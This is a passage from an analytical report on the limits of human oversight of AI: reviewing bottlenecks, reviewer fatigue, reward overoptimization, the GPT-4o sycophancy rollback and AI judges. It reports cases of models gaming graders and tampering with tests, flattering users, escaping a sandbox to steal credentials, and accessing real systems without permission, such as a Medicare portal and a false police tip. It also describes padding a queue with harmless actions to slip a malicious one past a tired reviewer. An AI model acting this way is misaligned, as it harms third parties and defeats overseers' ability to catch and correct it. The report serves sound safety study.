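where α is between 0 and 1. With α at one half, four times as much measurable work gives twice as much effective labour. Output keeps growing, only more slowly. Catalini and colleagues do argue elsewhere that reviewing can't keep pace with agents and that firms will have to sample, which is closer to the queue of 2,000 items, but that argument isn't in the production equations.

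### Why firms deploy work they haven't checked

Catalini and colleagues expect many firms with too few reviewers to use unchecked work rather than hold their agents back until the reviewers catch up, because a firm keeps the gains from that work while other people bear part of the harm.

Suppose one supplier contract in 2,000 ruins a supplier, at a total cost of $1 million to everyone affected. That averages $500 per contract, and reading a contract costs $50. If the company itself would lose only $60,000, reading saves it at most $30 per contract, so it does better to leave the contracts unread. If the law made it pay for all of the harm, it would do better to read them, assuming its buyers can recognise a ruinous contract. Waiting also costs money, since a contract saves the company nothing during its ten weeks in the queue, and a competitor may not wait.

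Hiring better reviewers may not help if their pay rises faster than their speed. A reviewer who takes half as long but charges three times as much per hour costs 50% more per check.

Catalini and colleagues sketch these incentives and leave formalizing them fully to a later version. In the core model, a firm uses agents whenever they cost less than people, regardless of the harm they might do, so the model assumes that firms deploy unchecked work. This assumption seems realistic, given what software companies have been doing.

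### What studies of programmers show

If checking takes up most of the time that AI saves, programmers should gain little from it. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned experienced open-source developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% (METR, 2026). The developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster.

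That result describes the tools of early 2025. In August 2025, METR started a second experiment with 57 developers, who submitted over 800 tasks. The ten who had been in the first study now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time saved. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

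Programmers report much larger gains when asked. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but said the work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Heavy checking wouldn't explain that difference, since it would reduce speed too. People may be using AI on less valuable tasks, or overestimating their speed, as the developers did in 2025. METR's early-2025 study measured checking separately by labelling screen recordings, and reviewing AI output took roughly 9% of the time on tasks where AI was allowed. That share could be very different now that agents write much more of the code.

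### Eight times as much code

Anthropic's *Understand Claude Code's impact with contribution metrics*, from January 2026, reports that the company's engineers were merging 67% more changes per day as they used Claude Code more. By the second quarter, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the typical engineer was merging eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024, and Claude had written over 80% of the code.

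Engineers' hours haven't grown eightfold along with their code, so the total human time per line, including writing and reading, has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. If careful reading used to take a quarter of the time spent on each line, engineers can no longer read every line as carefully. An automated Claude reviewer now reads each proposed change before it merges, and Fortune (2026) reports that a person still approves it. Even with this help, Anthropic says human code review has become a new bottleneck.

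Anthropic also warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what an eightfold rise means for research output. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and every line needed a fixed amount of other work, such as planning or running experiments. Even if coding took no time, they could do only twice as much of the other work, and so merge at most twice as much code. They merged eight times as much, so the amount of other work per line can't be fixed.

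Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents multiplied a researcher's output by about 2.5. If AI-written code takes 1.83 times as many lines to do the same thing, a figure Kwa calls sketchy, the estimate drops to about 2. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion. The calculation also doesn't show whether engineers needed less time per line because they had better tools, because the extra code mattered less, or because they read it less carefully.

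METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR tentatively credits AI assistance with about 80% of the current acceleration and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year. This is evidence against a tight cap from checking time, though much of it concerns tasks with clear answers, which are usually the easiest to check. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

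### How other teams review the extra code

Code changes have also become longer elsewhere. In DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size*, the median proposed change grew from 44 lines in July 2025 to 72 in June 2026. If reading time per line stayed the same, reviewing the median change would take 64% longer.

Some teams seem to be reviewing a smaller share of their changes. Trellis (2026) found that as its developers used more AI, the average number of comments per reviewed change fell only slightly, from 0.89 to 0.84. It interprets this as a sign that AI-written code doesn't need more corrections, although reviewers who read less carefully would also leave fewer comments. Across all changes, including those that no person reviewed, the average fell further, from 0.67 to 0.51. If unreviewed changes got no comments, these averages imply that the share of changes people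 reviewed fell from about 75% to 61%.

Amplifying's *Coding Agents* looked at 230 agent-written changes merged into established projects in May and June 2026. Of these, 44% had no recorded human reviewer. For OpenAI's Codex, the median time from proposal to merge was 11 minutes. The sample is small, and the developer who ran the agent may have read the code without being recorded as a reviewer.

### A conference with twice as many papers

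The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, faced a similar queue. Its 2025 and 2026 editions each received about 800 papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* forecast 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027, or many more without new rules, because AI now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC limited each author to five papers and still received 1,665, according to its public list. If three people read each paper and the 99 programme committee members did all the reading, each member would have about 50 papers.

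The conference also makes authors do some of the work. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names, and each needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the result. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but a person has to give the talk. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch the video, but they let reviewers reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits.

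This saves reviewers time because they can notice in minutes that an author doesn't understand a proof that might take days to read. It also makes authors put some effort into each submission, however quickly an AI wrote the paper. But a good talk doesn't show that a proof is correct, and an AI-written proof can be correct even if the author explains it badly. The committee calls the new rules experiments.

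### When more checking makes things less safe

In the cases discussed so far, each check was equally good, however many came before it. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026), the reviewer gets tired, so later checks are less reliable. A program scores the risk of each action that a coding agent proposes, such as deleting files, and sends the riskier ones to a person for approval. Of 125 such actions, Turan judged that 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked.

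The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until it reaches its capacity. Its reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further action it reviews, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, it misses a fifth of dangerous actions by the 35th review and four-fifths from the 65th onward.

| Reviews before fatigue sets in | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the reviewer sees everything |
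|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety first improves as the program sends more actions to the reviewer, then worsens as fatigue outweighs the extra coverage. An attacker can exploit this fatigue by placing many harmless actions before a malicious one. If the program sends 88% of harmless actions for review, a reviewer with a capacity of 25 approves a malicious action 40% of the time when it follows 50 harmless ones. If the program sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer starts making mistakes.

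Turan stresses that the fall in safety follows from the assumed fatigue and isn't a finding about real people. The simulated reviewer never takes a break, and Turan considered two-thirds of the actions dangerous, which is probably far more than in ordinary use. The labels are also open to dispute, since when Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, they agreed only moderately about which actions were risky. The percentages aren't reliable estimates for any real team, but the mechanism is plausible. If a company sends its buyers every routine contract to review, they may do a worse job of reading the unusual ones.

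### Losing the skill to check

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing AI agents erodes people's skills over months and years. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that operators of automated systems get out of practice and so are least prepared when the automation fails. In the research they review, experienced programmers treated an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

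Mitchell and colleagues' paper is a position paper, and some of its evidence is self-reported. They also respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while following a plan with many steps. This is a good reason to expect adaptation to be harder, but it doesn't show that people won't adapt.

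Catalini and colleagues make a related argument about beginners. In their model, people's experience eventually levels off at the time they spend on routine work and deliberate practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If agents do half of the routine work and nobody practises instead, experience eventually halves and every check takes twice as long. The model leaves out anything people learn from checking, so it probably exaggerates the loss.

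Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular breaks, planted errors to test whether reviewers are paying attention, and time spent doing the underlying work without AI. These measures take up reviewing time. If each of the ten reviewers spent one of their six hours working without AI, they would make 150 checks a day instead of 180.

### Work that nobody needs to check

The main objection to the cap is that a lot of AI work is useful even if nobody checks it. A check is worth making only if the expected harm it prevents is greater than its cost. Suppose an internal chart has a 5% chance of being wrong and a mistake would cost $20. Even a perfect check would save $1 on average, so it isn't worth paying someone $10 to do it. Kwa mentions that people at METR have AI write tools they would never have written by hand, such as a program that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. If the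 drawing is wrong, someone may lose a few minutes of work.

This objection exposes a weakness in Catalini and colleagues' model. In their production equations, unverified agent work contributes nothing, even when the agents do exactly what people want. Companies evidently find some unverified work useful, since they merge so much code without a human reviewer.

The objection seems largely right about usefulness. If only 5% of jobs need checking, and each check takes a quarter of the time the job used to take, checking caps the speed-up at eightyfold. Other human work would limit the speed-up well before that. If people also spent 5% of the old time giving instructions for each job, the speed-up would be only sixteenfold.

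Checking time still limits how much AI can usefully do where mistakes are expensive or hard to undo, and someone has to identify those jobs. Walmart uses product margins to do this, and Assembled's software looks for low-risk changes. Either rule can leave a dangerous item unchecked, such as a low-margin contract that a small supplier needs to stay in business.

A company can also make mistakes easier to undo. If either side could cancel any contract within 90 days, buyers could leave more contracts unread, but only if a supplier in trouble spoke up, or someone at the company noticed the problem, before the 90 days ran out.

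## What goes wrong when systems are built with too little oversight

A right to cancel helps only if someone notices the problem in time, and people who build AI systems have often noticed problems late. Sometimes they never told the system about something that mattered. Other times they rewarded approval instead of quality, used a grader that was easy to fool, or did not look at the results for months.

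### A goal with something left out

If a company tells its contract agent to maximise savings, the goal omits its suppliers' survival. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when such an omission does harm. In the paper's model, people want more of each of L attributes of the world, but the goal they give the agent covers only J < L of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute has a lowest possible value. The agent maximises its goal and gives no weight to the attributes outside it.

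Suppose a company can divide 10 points between savings, s, and the health of a supplier, h. The true value to the company is √s + √h, so each extra point of either is worth less than the one before. The company tells the agent only to raise savings.

| Savings | Supplier's health | Real value to the company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 7 | 4.38 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 7 | 3 | 4.38 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
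| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The company gains until savings reach 5, then starts to lose, and ends up worse off than when it began. The agent continues past 5 because it can trade the supplier's health for more savings as long as any health is left, so it can settle only where that health is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in general, if the agent settles anywhere, every attribute left out of the goal is at its lowest value.

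In the example, the damage stops at 3.16 because the supplier's health can't fall below zero. The main theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. For any bad outcome people name, pursuing the incomplete goal eventually leads to something worse if a neglected attribute can fall far enough. Roughly, this is guaranteed for every incomplete goal only if any large enough change to the world is impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns are one reason to expect this condition to hold. The guarantee would fail if a point of savings were always worth two points of supplier health, because the company would then keep gaining as the agent ruined the supplier.

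Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement in the goal because those are easier to measure. The total value rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. Choosing any other pair of attributes also leads to a loss in the end.

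People can avoid the loss by repeatedly revising the goal, provided the agent never wastes resources, meaning that it lowers a neglected attribute only to raise one in its goal. They can then be sure of an improvement if they always point the agent at the attributes that matter most at that moment and revise the goal before the attributes have changed much. In the example, the company would tell the agent to stop when savings reached 5. The guarantee covers only small changes between revisions, so if the agent works ten times as fast, people have to revise its goal ten times as often. If the agent might waste resources, people can rule out a loss only by switching it off immediately.

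The agent could also leave everything outside its goal unchanged, so that any progress on the goal would be real progress. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that this is hard to arrange when there are many such things and most of them are unknown.

The theorem is about an agent that gives no weight to what its goal leaves out and never stops optimising. Current language models don't fit this description well. They have learned from their training text that companies usually don't want to bankrupt their suppliers, so a model told to save money still gives the suppliers some weight. But that knowledge isn't a reliable safeguard. The leading models in the vending-machine simulation had presumably learned just as much about honest business, and they still deceived their suppliers when told to make as much money as possible.

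### When more training makes the result worse

A reward model also leaves things out, because it only approximates what people want. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao et al., 2022) measured what happens when a language model is trained too hard to score well on that approximation. Testing this with real people would have required a huge number of judgements, so Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained other reward models to imitate it, trained a language model to score well on the imitations, and then scored the results with the gold model.

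The gold score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the researchers fitted the gain in gold score with the formula

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where d measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. With α = 2 and β = 1, chosen here for illustration, the gain peaks at 2.7 when d is 2.7. By the time d reaches 7.4 the gain has vanished, and at d = 10 the outputs are worse than before training. Whatever the constants, the formula implies that the whole gain is gone once the model has moved about 2.7 times as far as it should have.

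Gao and colleagues found that the constants change smoothly with the size of the reward model, which let them predict how high the gold score would get. A developer could in principle stop training when the gold score peaks, but the reward model's score, which the developer can easily see, doesn't show when that happens. Finding the peak requires new human judgements of the model's current outputs, or a formula previously fitted to such judgements.

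The pattern also appears without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train a language model directly on people's choices. They used GPT-4 to judge quality, and the same formula fitted well, with about half the error of a simple quadratic curve. They also corrected for length, since models often learn that longer answers win, but this did not prevent the decline and may have made it worse.

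Both studies used an AI model in place of human judges, so they show how an imperfect copy of a judge diverges from the judge, but not the effect of the judge's own mistakes. When people are the judges, training can also exploit their mistakes, as it did with the readers who accepted more wrong answers after RLHF. It is unclear how many more human comparisons a developer would need to train twice as far before quality declines. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data but did not find a scaling law for it.

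### An update that users liked

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two accounts of what had happened.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the model on several reward signals at once, including whether answers were correct, safe and helpful. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI considers this signal useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

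OpenAI tested the update before releasing it. The automatic evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none specifically reported flattery. OpenAI's tests for approving releases did not include one for flattery, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time.

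Testers were uneasy about the update, but the company released it because the data showed that users had responded well. The company later said this was "the wrong call".

The trial with users was a weak check because it measured some of the same things that were used in training. OpenAI's trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between two answers, and how much people use the model. A model that has learned to get thumbs-ups will probably do well in such a trial, whether or not its answers are good for people. More users would have made the result more precise but no more informative about flattery. The testers were few and their impressions were vague, but they were judging something the clicks didn't record.

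Users also rate an answer soon after reading it, often before they can tell whether it helped them. Someone may give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises a poor business plan, then regret the plan a year later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It also said one default personality can't suit everyone when 500 million people use ChatGPT each week.

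OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company didn't report separate tests of each change. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations, so the thumbs signal may not be the only cause. OpenAI has since said that it will test for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to hold back a release even when its metrics are good.

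### Learning to satisfy the grader

Flattery doesn't affect a program that grades coding tasks, but a model can still cheat it, for example by changing the tests instead of fixing the code. This reward hacking produces bad code, and Anthropic has found that it can also lead to other kinds of misbehaviour.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of an experimental model trained on real coding tasks used to develop Claude. The model learned to cheat and, according to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, also began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained or told it to.

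In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, the researchers tried to undo the damage with RLHF, which worked only partly. According to chrisg777's notes on the study, the model then behaved well in some situations and badly in others. Such a model may be worse for an overseer than one that always behaves badly, because tests might cover only the situations where it behaves well. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable did more to stop the misbehavior from spreading. Perhaps a model that cheats with permission doesn't learn that it gets ahead by breaking rules. But permission doesn't make the grader harder to fool, so developers still have to fix the tasks if they want good code.

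Longer training may also make models put more weight on satisfying their grader. This is hard to tell from ordinary behaviour, because a model that writes code in the style its grader rewards may believe that the user wants that style too. Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, therefore took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader favoured one thing while its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader favoured. This was a single run of one model, and safety training might have changed the result.

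In August 2026, Anthropic researchers tested a more extreme case (Qi, Wright and colleagues, 2026, *Training a misaligned reward seeker*). They trained a large Claude model on 80 real training environments that the company knew were vulnerable to cheating, then put it in simulated cybersecurity exercises. The model broke out of its sandbox (an isolated space for testing software), stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. In other tests, it tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons to satisfy a grader. Before training on these environments, the model had never carried out an unauthorised attack.

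The model seemed well behaved whenever there was no clear grader and no high score to gain by cheating. The researchers found no sign that it had a goal of preserving itself or sabotaging research. They also found it very hard to tell from normal behavioural tests that anything was wrong.

Qi, Wright and colleagues consider the model a plausible stand-in for one whose developers made no serious effort to prevent cheating. Anthropic's production models misbehaved less in the same cybersecurity simulations. The experiment therefore supports Anthropic's claim that its efforts help, though the company has an obvious interest in that conclusion.

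Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in early 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its human reviewers could vet them. Automated monitors flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of those in use, for problems that included cheating, broken tasks and wrong settings. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so some flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

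Some of the cheating had been visible earlier. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training for its Mythos Preview model. The model had started writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic suspects, but hasn't established, that flaws of this kind contributed to several incidents in which its models accessed real computer systems without permission.

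### When nobody looks in time

A model can also do harm that nobody notices for weeks. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending failed to get private data from one Australian government body, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards, and that it retrieved both public and non-public data.

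OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened, following a review of billions of past agent runs. The company told the Australian government 29 days later by emailing an inbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, but the prime minister said the company had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

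More monitoring could have shortened the 54 days. It would have helped less during the next 29 days, because OpenAI already knew about the breach but had not told the people who could fix the portal.

A month after the breach, on 18 July, Anthropic was testing a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. The model had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). One page described an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a police form for tips. Claude filled in the form, claiming it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no investigator received it.

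Anthropic had told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the instructions "did not rule out form submissions". Whoever wrote them had anticipated several ways to do damage on a website but missed this one. The omission would have mattered less if somebody had been watching, but the company took more than two months to detect and report the tip, a delay that the police called "unacceptable".

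Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October along with other cases, in which Claude had run commands on outside servers and worked around restrictions to reach data that required payment. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases found so far had minimal real-world effects. The company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

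Searching old records is slow because there are so many. When Anthropic looked for cases where Claude had broken into real systems during cybersecurity tests, it first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this scan missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million of these, and Claude reviewed them. A person reading one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 77 years to read the 9.2 million, and about 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

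Checks can also be switched off and stay off longer than anyone intended. Anthropic uses filters to stop its models from helping people build biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that these filters did not cover conversations with the company's contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. This problem differs from having too few reviewers because filters take little human time once they work, but somebody still has to check that they are running.

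### Drifting towards what people can measure

Each of these failures involved one company's system. Christiano's 2019 post *What failure looks like* describes how similar failures could add up across a whole society without any single disaster to warn people.

Machine learning works much better for goals that people can measure than for goals they can't, because developers can try many things and keep what scores well. Christiano therefore expects AI to become better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true, and better at lowering the number of reported crimes than at preventing crime. In his scenario, people notice the difference for a while and improve the measures. Eventually the economy becomes too complicated for that, so they rely on AI systems to identify what is going wrong, but those systems have also learned to do well on measures. People gradually lose control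 over the direction of society, even as companies report profits and governments report progress.

The second part of the post is about systems that seek influence, which training might produce by accident because influence is useful for many goals, including getting a high score. Such a system would have reason to behave well while people could still correct it. A crisis, such as a war or a natural disaster, might then lead to failures that people could not recover from.

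The systems in the first part of Christiano's story can be just as general and as capable of acting independently as those in the second, though some readers took them to be narrow tools. Another reader worried that a malicious person might corrupt an AI system that people already understood poorly, which the story doesn't exclude. The story leaves out war and sudden leaps in AI ability as causes so that readers can judge whether there is a danger even under ordinary conditions.

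People can replace a bad measure when they notice that it is failing. Millions of people could see that ChatGPT had started to flatter them, and OpenAI withdrew the model within days. Life has also improved in many ways even though schools, police forces and companies have worked with flawed targets for generations. But some failures are hard to see. If an AI system kept reported crime low by discouraging people from reporting it, officials would struggle to spot the problem because the statistics they relied on would show little crime.

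The outcome depends on whether AI improves people's ability to check results as quickly as it improves the pursuit of targets. A company could use AI to push its suppliers' prices down, and also to check their accounts and warn of coming bankruptcies. It has a clear incentive to push prices down, but less incentive to pay for the warnings if somebody else bears much of the loss from a bankruptcy. Christiano's post gives reasons to expect the pursuit of targets to improve faster, but it doesn't measure either rate.

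In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that the risk of failing to align AI makes the future 10% to 20% worse in expectation. That figure takes into account the chance that nothing goes wrong. He thought the loss would be close to 100% if people failed completely.

### How bad the failures have been

The known incidents have done much less damage than that. The false tip went to a spam folder, and the Medicare agent apparently saw no patients' records. More serious behaviour has occurred in tests with safeguards switched off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that a Claude model went beyond its instructions in 9 of 43 runs of a UK AI Security Institute cybersecurity exercise, in ways that affected real people and organisations.

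In its separate assessment of the four break-ins, Anthropic says the models kept to their assigned exercises, never tried to hide evidence, and in some cases tried to stop. This suggests the models were reckless in pursuing a task more than hostile. But when researchers edited one transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked the systems, while acknowledging that it might do real harm.

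A record of known incidents also can't include harm that nobody has noticed. The fourth break-in went unnoticed for about seven months, and Anthropic came across the transcripts while gathering material for outside reviewers. A large enough disaster would be hard to miss, so the absence of one is still informative, but it is weaker evidence about subtle or slow damage of the kind Christiano describes.

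Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. It lists among its limitations that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes and may recognise tests more often than it expects.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied entirely on the internal version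 of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

If models' limited ability is the main protection, that protection will weaken as models improve, even if oversight stays as good as it is now. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. To keep the risk low as models improve, Anthropic would need evidence that its safeguards work on models able to cause a catastrophe. The vetting of its training environments had already fallen behind with less capable models.

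## How far AI judges can replace human ones

If people can't vet everything AI systems produce, other AI systems could do most of the vetting. How much this helps depends on how much people would still have to judge and whether they could judge it well.

### Correcting a cheap score with a few careful ones

Christiano proposed one way to economise in an early essay on AI control, a term that then meant roughly what alignment means now. Suppose a cheap score R is available for everything an agent does, such as the savings on a contract, while a careful human judgement A is expensive. The developer rewards the agent with R every time. In a random fraction ε of cases, someone also works out A, and the developer adds a correction of

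(A − R) / ε

If people check 1% of cases, each correction is a hundred times the gap between the two scores, which makes up for the 99 cases in which nobody looked. The average reward is

R + ε × (A − R) / ε = A

so on average the agent receives the careful judgement, even though people supply it only one time in a hundred.

The drawback is noise. The variance of the reward is

(A − R)² × (1 − ε) / ε

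If the gap is 0.1 and people check 1% of cases, the standard deviation is about 1, ten times the gap. Halving the gap halves the standard deviation, or lets people check a quarter as many cases for the same standard deviation. A score R that is closer to A therefore saves a lot of human time. Christiano suggests training a model to predict A from all the available information, then correcting that prediction instead of R.

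For the company with 20,000 contracts a year, checking 1% means reading 200, at a cost of $10,000 instead of $1 million. Averaged over all 20,000, the noise shrinks to about 0.007, so the company would know the average quality of its contracts quite precisely. It would know much less about any contract nobody read. If ten contracts a year ruin a supplier, a 1% check has less than a 10% chance of including one of them. Christiano acknowledges a version of this problem, writing that the need to handle adversarial errors, rather than a shortage of information, sets the minimum rate of checking.

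The method also treats A as the truth. If a buyer overlooks a hidden problem that the savings score also leaves out, A − R is zero and the correction does nothing.

Researchers now use similar arithmetic to evaluate models. In prediction-powered inference, an AI judge scores a large set of outputs and people score a smaller set. Researchers measure the AI judge's average error on the smaller set and subtract it from the judge's average score on the large one. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the result is unbiased whatever the size of the two sets, provided they are independent samples of the same kind of work.

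The share of human labels that an AI judge can replace depends on ρ, the correlation between the AI's scores and people's. According to *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025), a researcher can use a fraction ρ² fewer human labels without losing precision. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, at which 100 human labels combined with AI scores give about the same precision as 150 human labels alone.

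AI judges don't always agree with people often enough to replace most human labels. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences in 68.34% of comparisons. If each option wins half the time, the squared correlation between the model's choices and people's (ρ²) is about 0.13, so the model could replace only about 13% of the human labels. To replace 90%, it would have to agree with people about 97% of the time. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between people, which no judge could predict.

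Even without a good AI judge, the number of human judgements doesn't have to grow with the amount of AI work. Judging about 1,000 randomly chosen outputs is enough to estimate an approval rate to within three percentage points, whether the AI produced a hundred thousand outputs or a hundred million.

### Using a slow AI system to train a fast one

Christiano also argued that aligned AI need not be expensive to run. Suppose a system that does what people want is slow and costs ten times as much to run as an ordinary one. Few companies would buy it, but developers could use it to score a fast system's work during training, and the fast system could then work without it. If the slow system judged one training decision in a hundred, it would add about 10% to the total cost of making those decisions and nothing to the cost of using the finished product.

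The overseer can spend far longer evaluating a decision than the agent spent making it. Christiano imagines spending several hours on a decision the agent made in a minute, using hundreds of queries to AI assistants as capable as the agent.

The argument assumes that a slow, trustworthy system exists and that people can know it is trustworthy, which already takes a lot of human judgement. The overseer's scores must reflect everything the agent can tell about what people value. This is the informed-oversight condition again, and extra time and assistants make it easier to meet. The fast system must also behave as well in use as it did when the overseer was scoring it. Christiano thought all this was realistic but far from certain, and suspected that society could cope if aligned AI cost 10% more than the alternative, or even twice as much.

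### When people write the rules and AI applies them

Developers already use several substitutes for direct human judgement. The oldest is the reward model, which still needs new human comparisons as the system changes.

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model judges how well each response follows principles written by people, such as "never mislead a supplier about terms already agreed". Training uses the verdict as the reward. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, which *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites as a demonstration that principles can substitute for continuous human judgement. People still have to write the principles, and *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) adds that developers also rely on people to train and evaluate the AI raters.

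With a rubric, an expert lists what a good answer to one task must contain, an AI judge marks each item, and the total becomes the score. A procurement lawyer grading a contract negotiation might ask whether the price fell, whether the contract still penalizes late delivery, and whether the supplier can still cover its costs. The AI judge can then use an hour of the lawyer's work to score thousands of attempts, but it will overlook any danger the lawyer didn't list. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) observes that attempts to fix unreliable AI ratings often bring experts back to design rubrics and select data.

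Using several AI judges doesn't necessarily help, because similar models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), no panel of AI judges was significantly more accurate than the best single judge.

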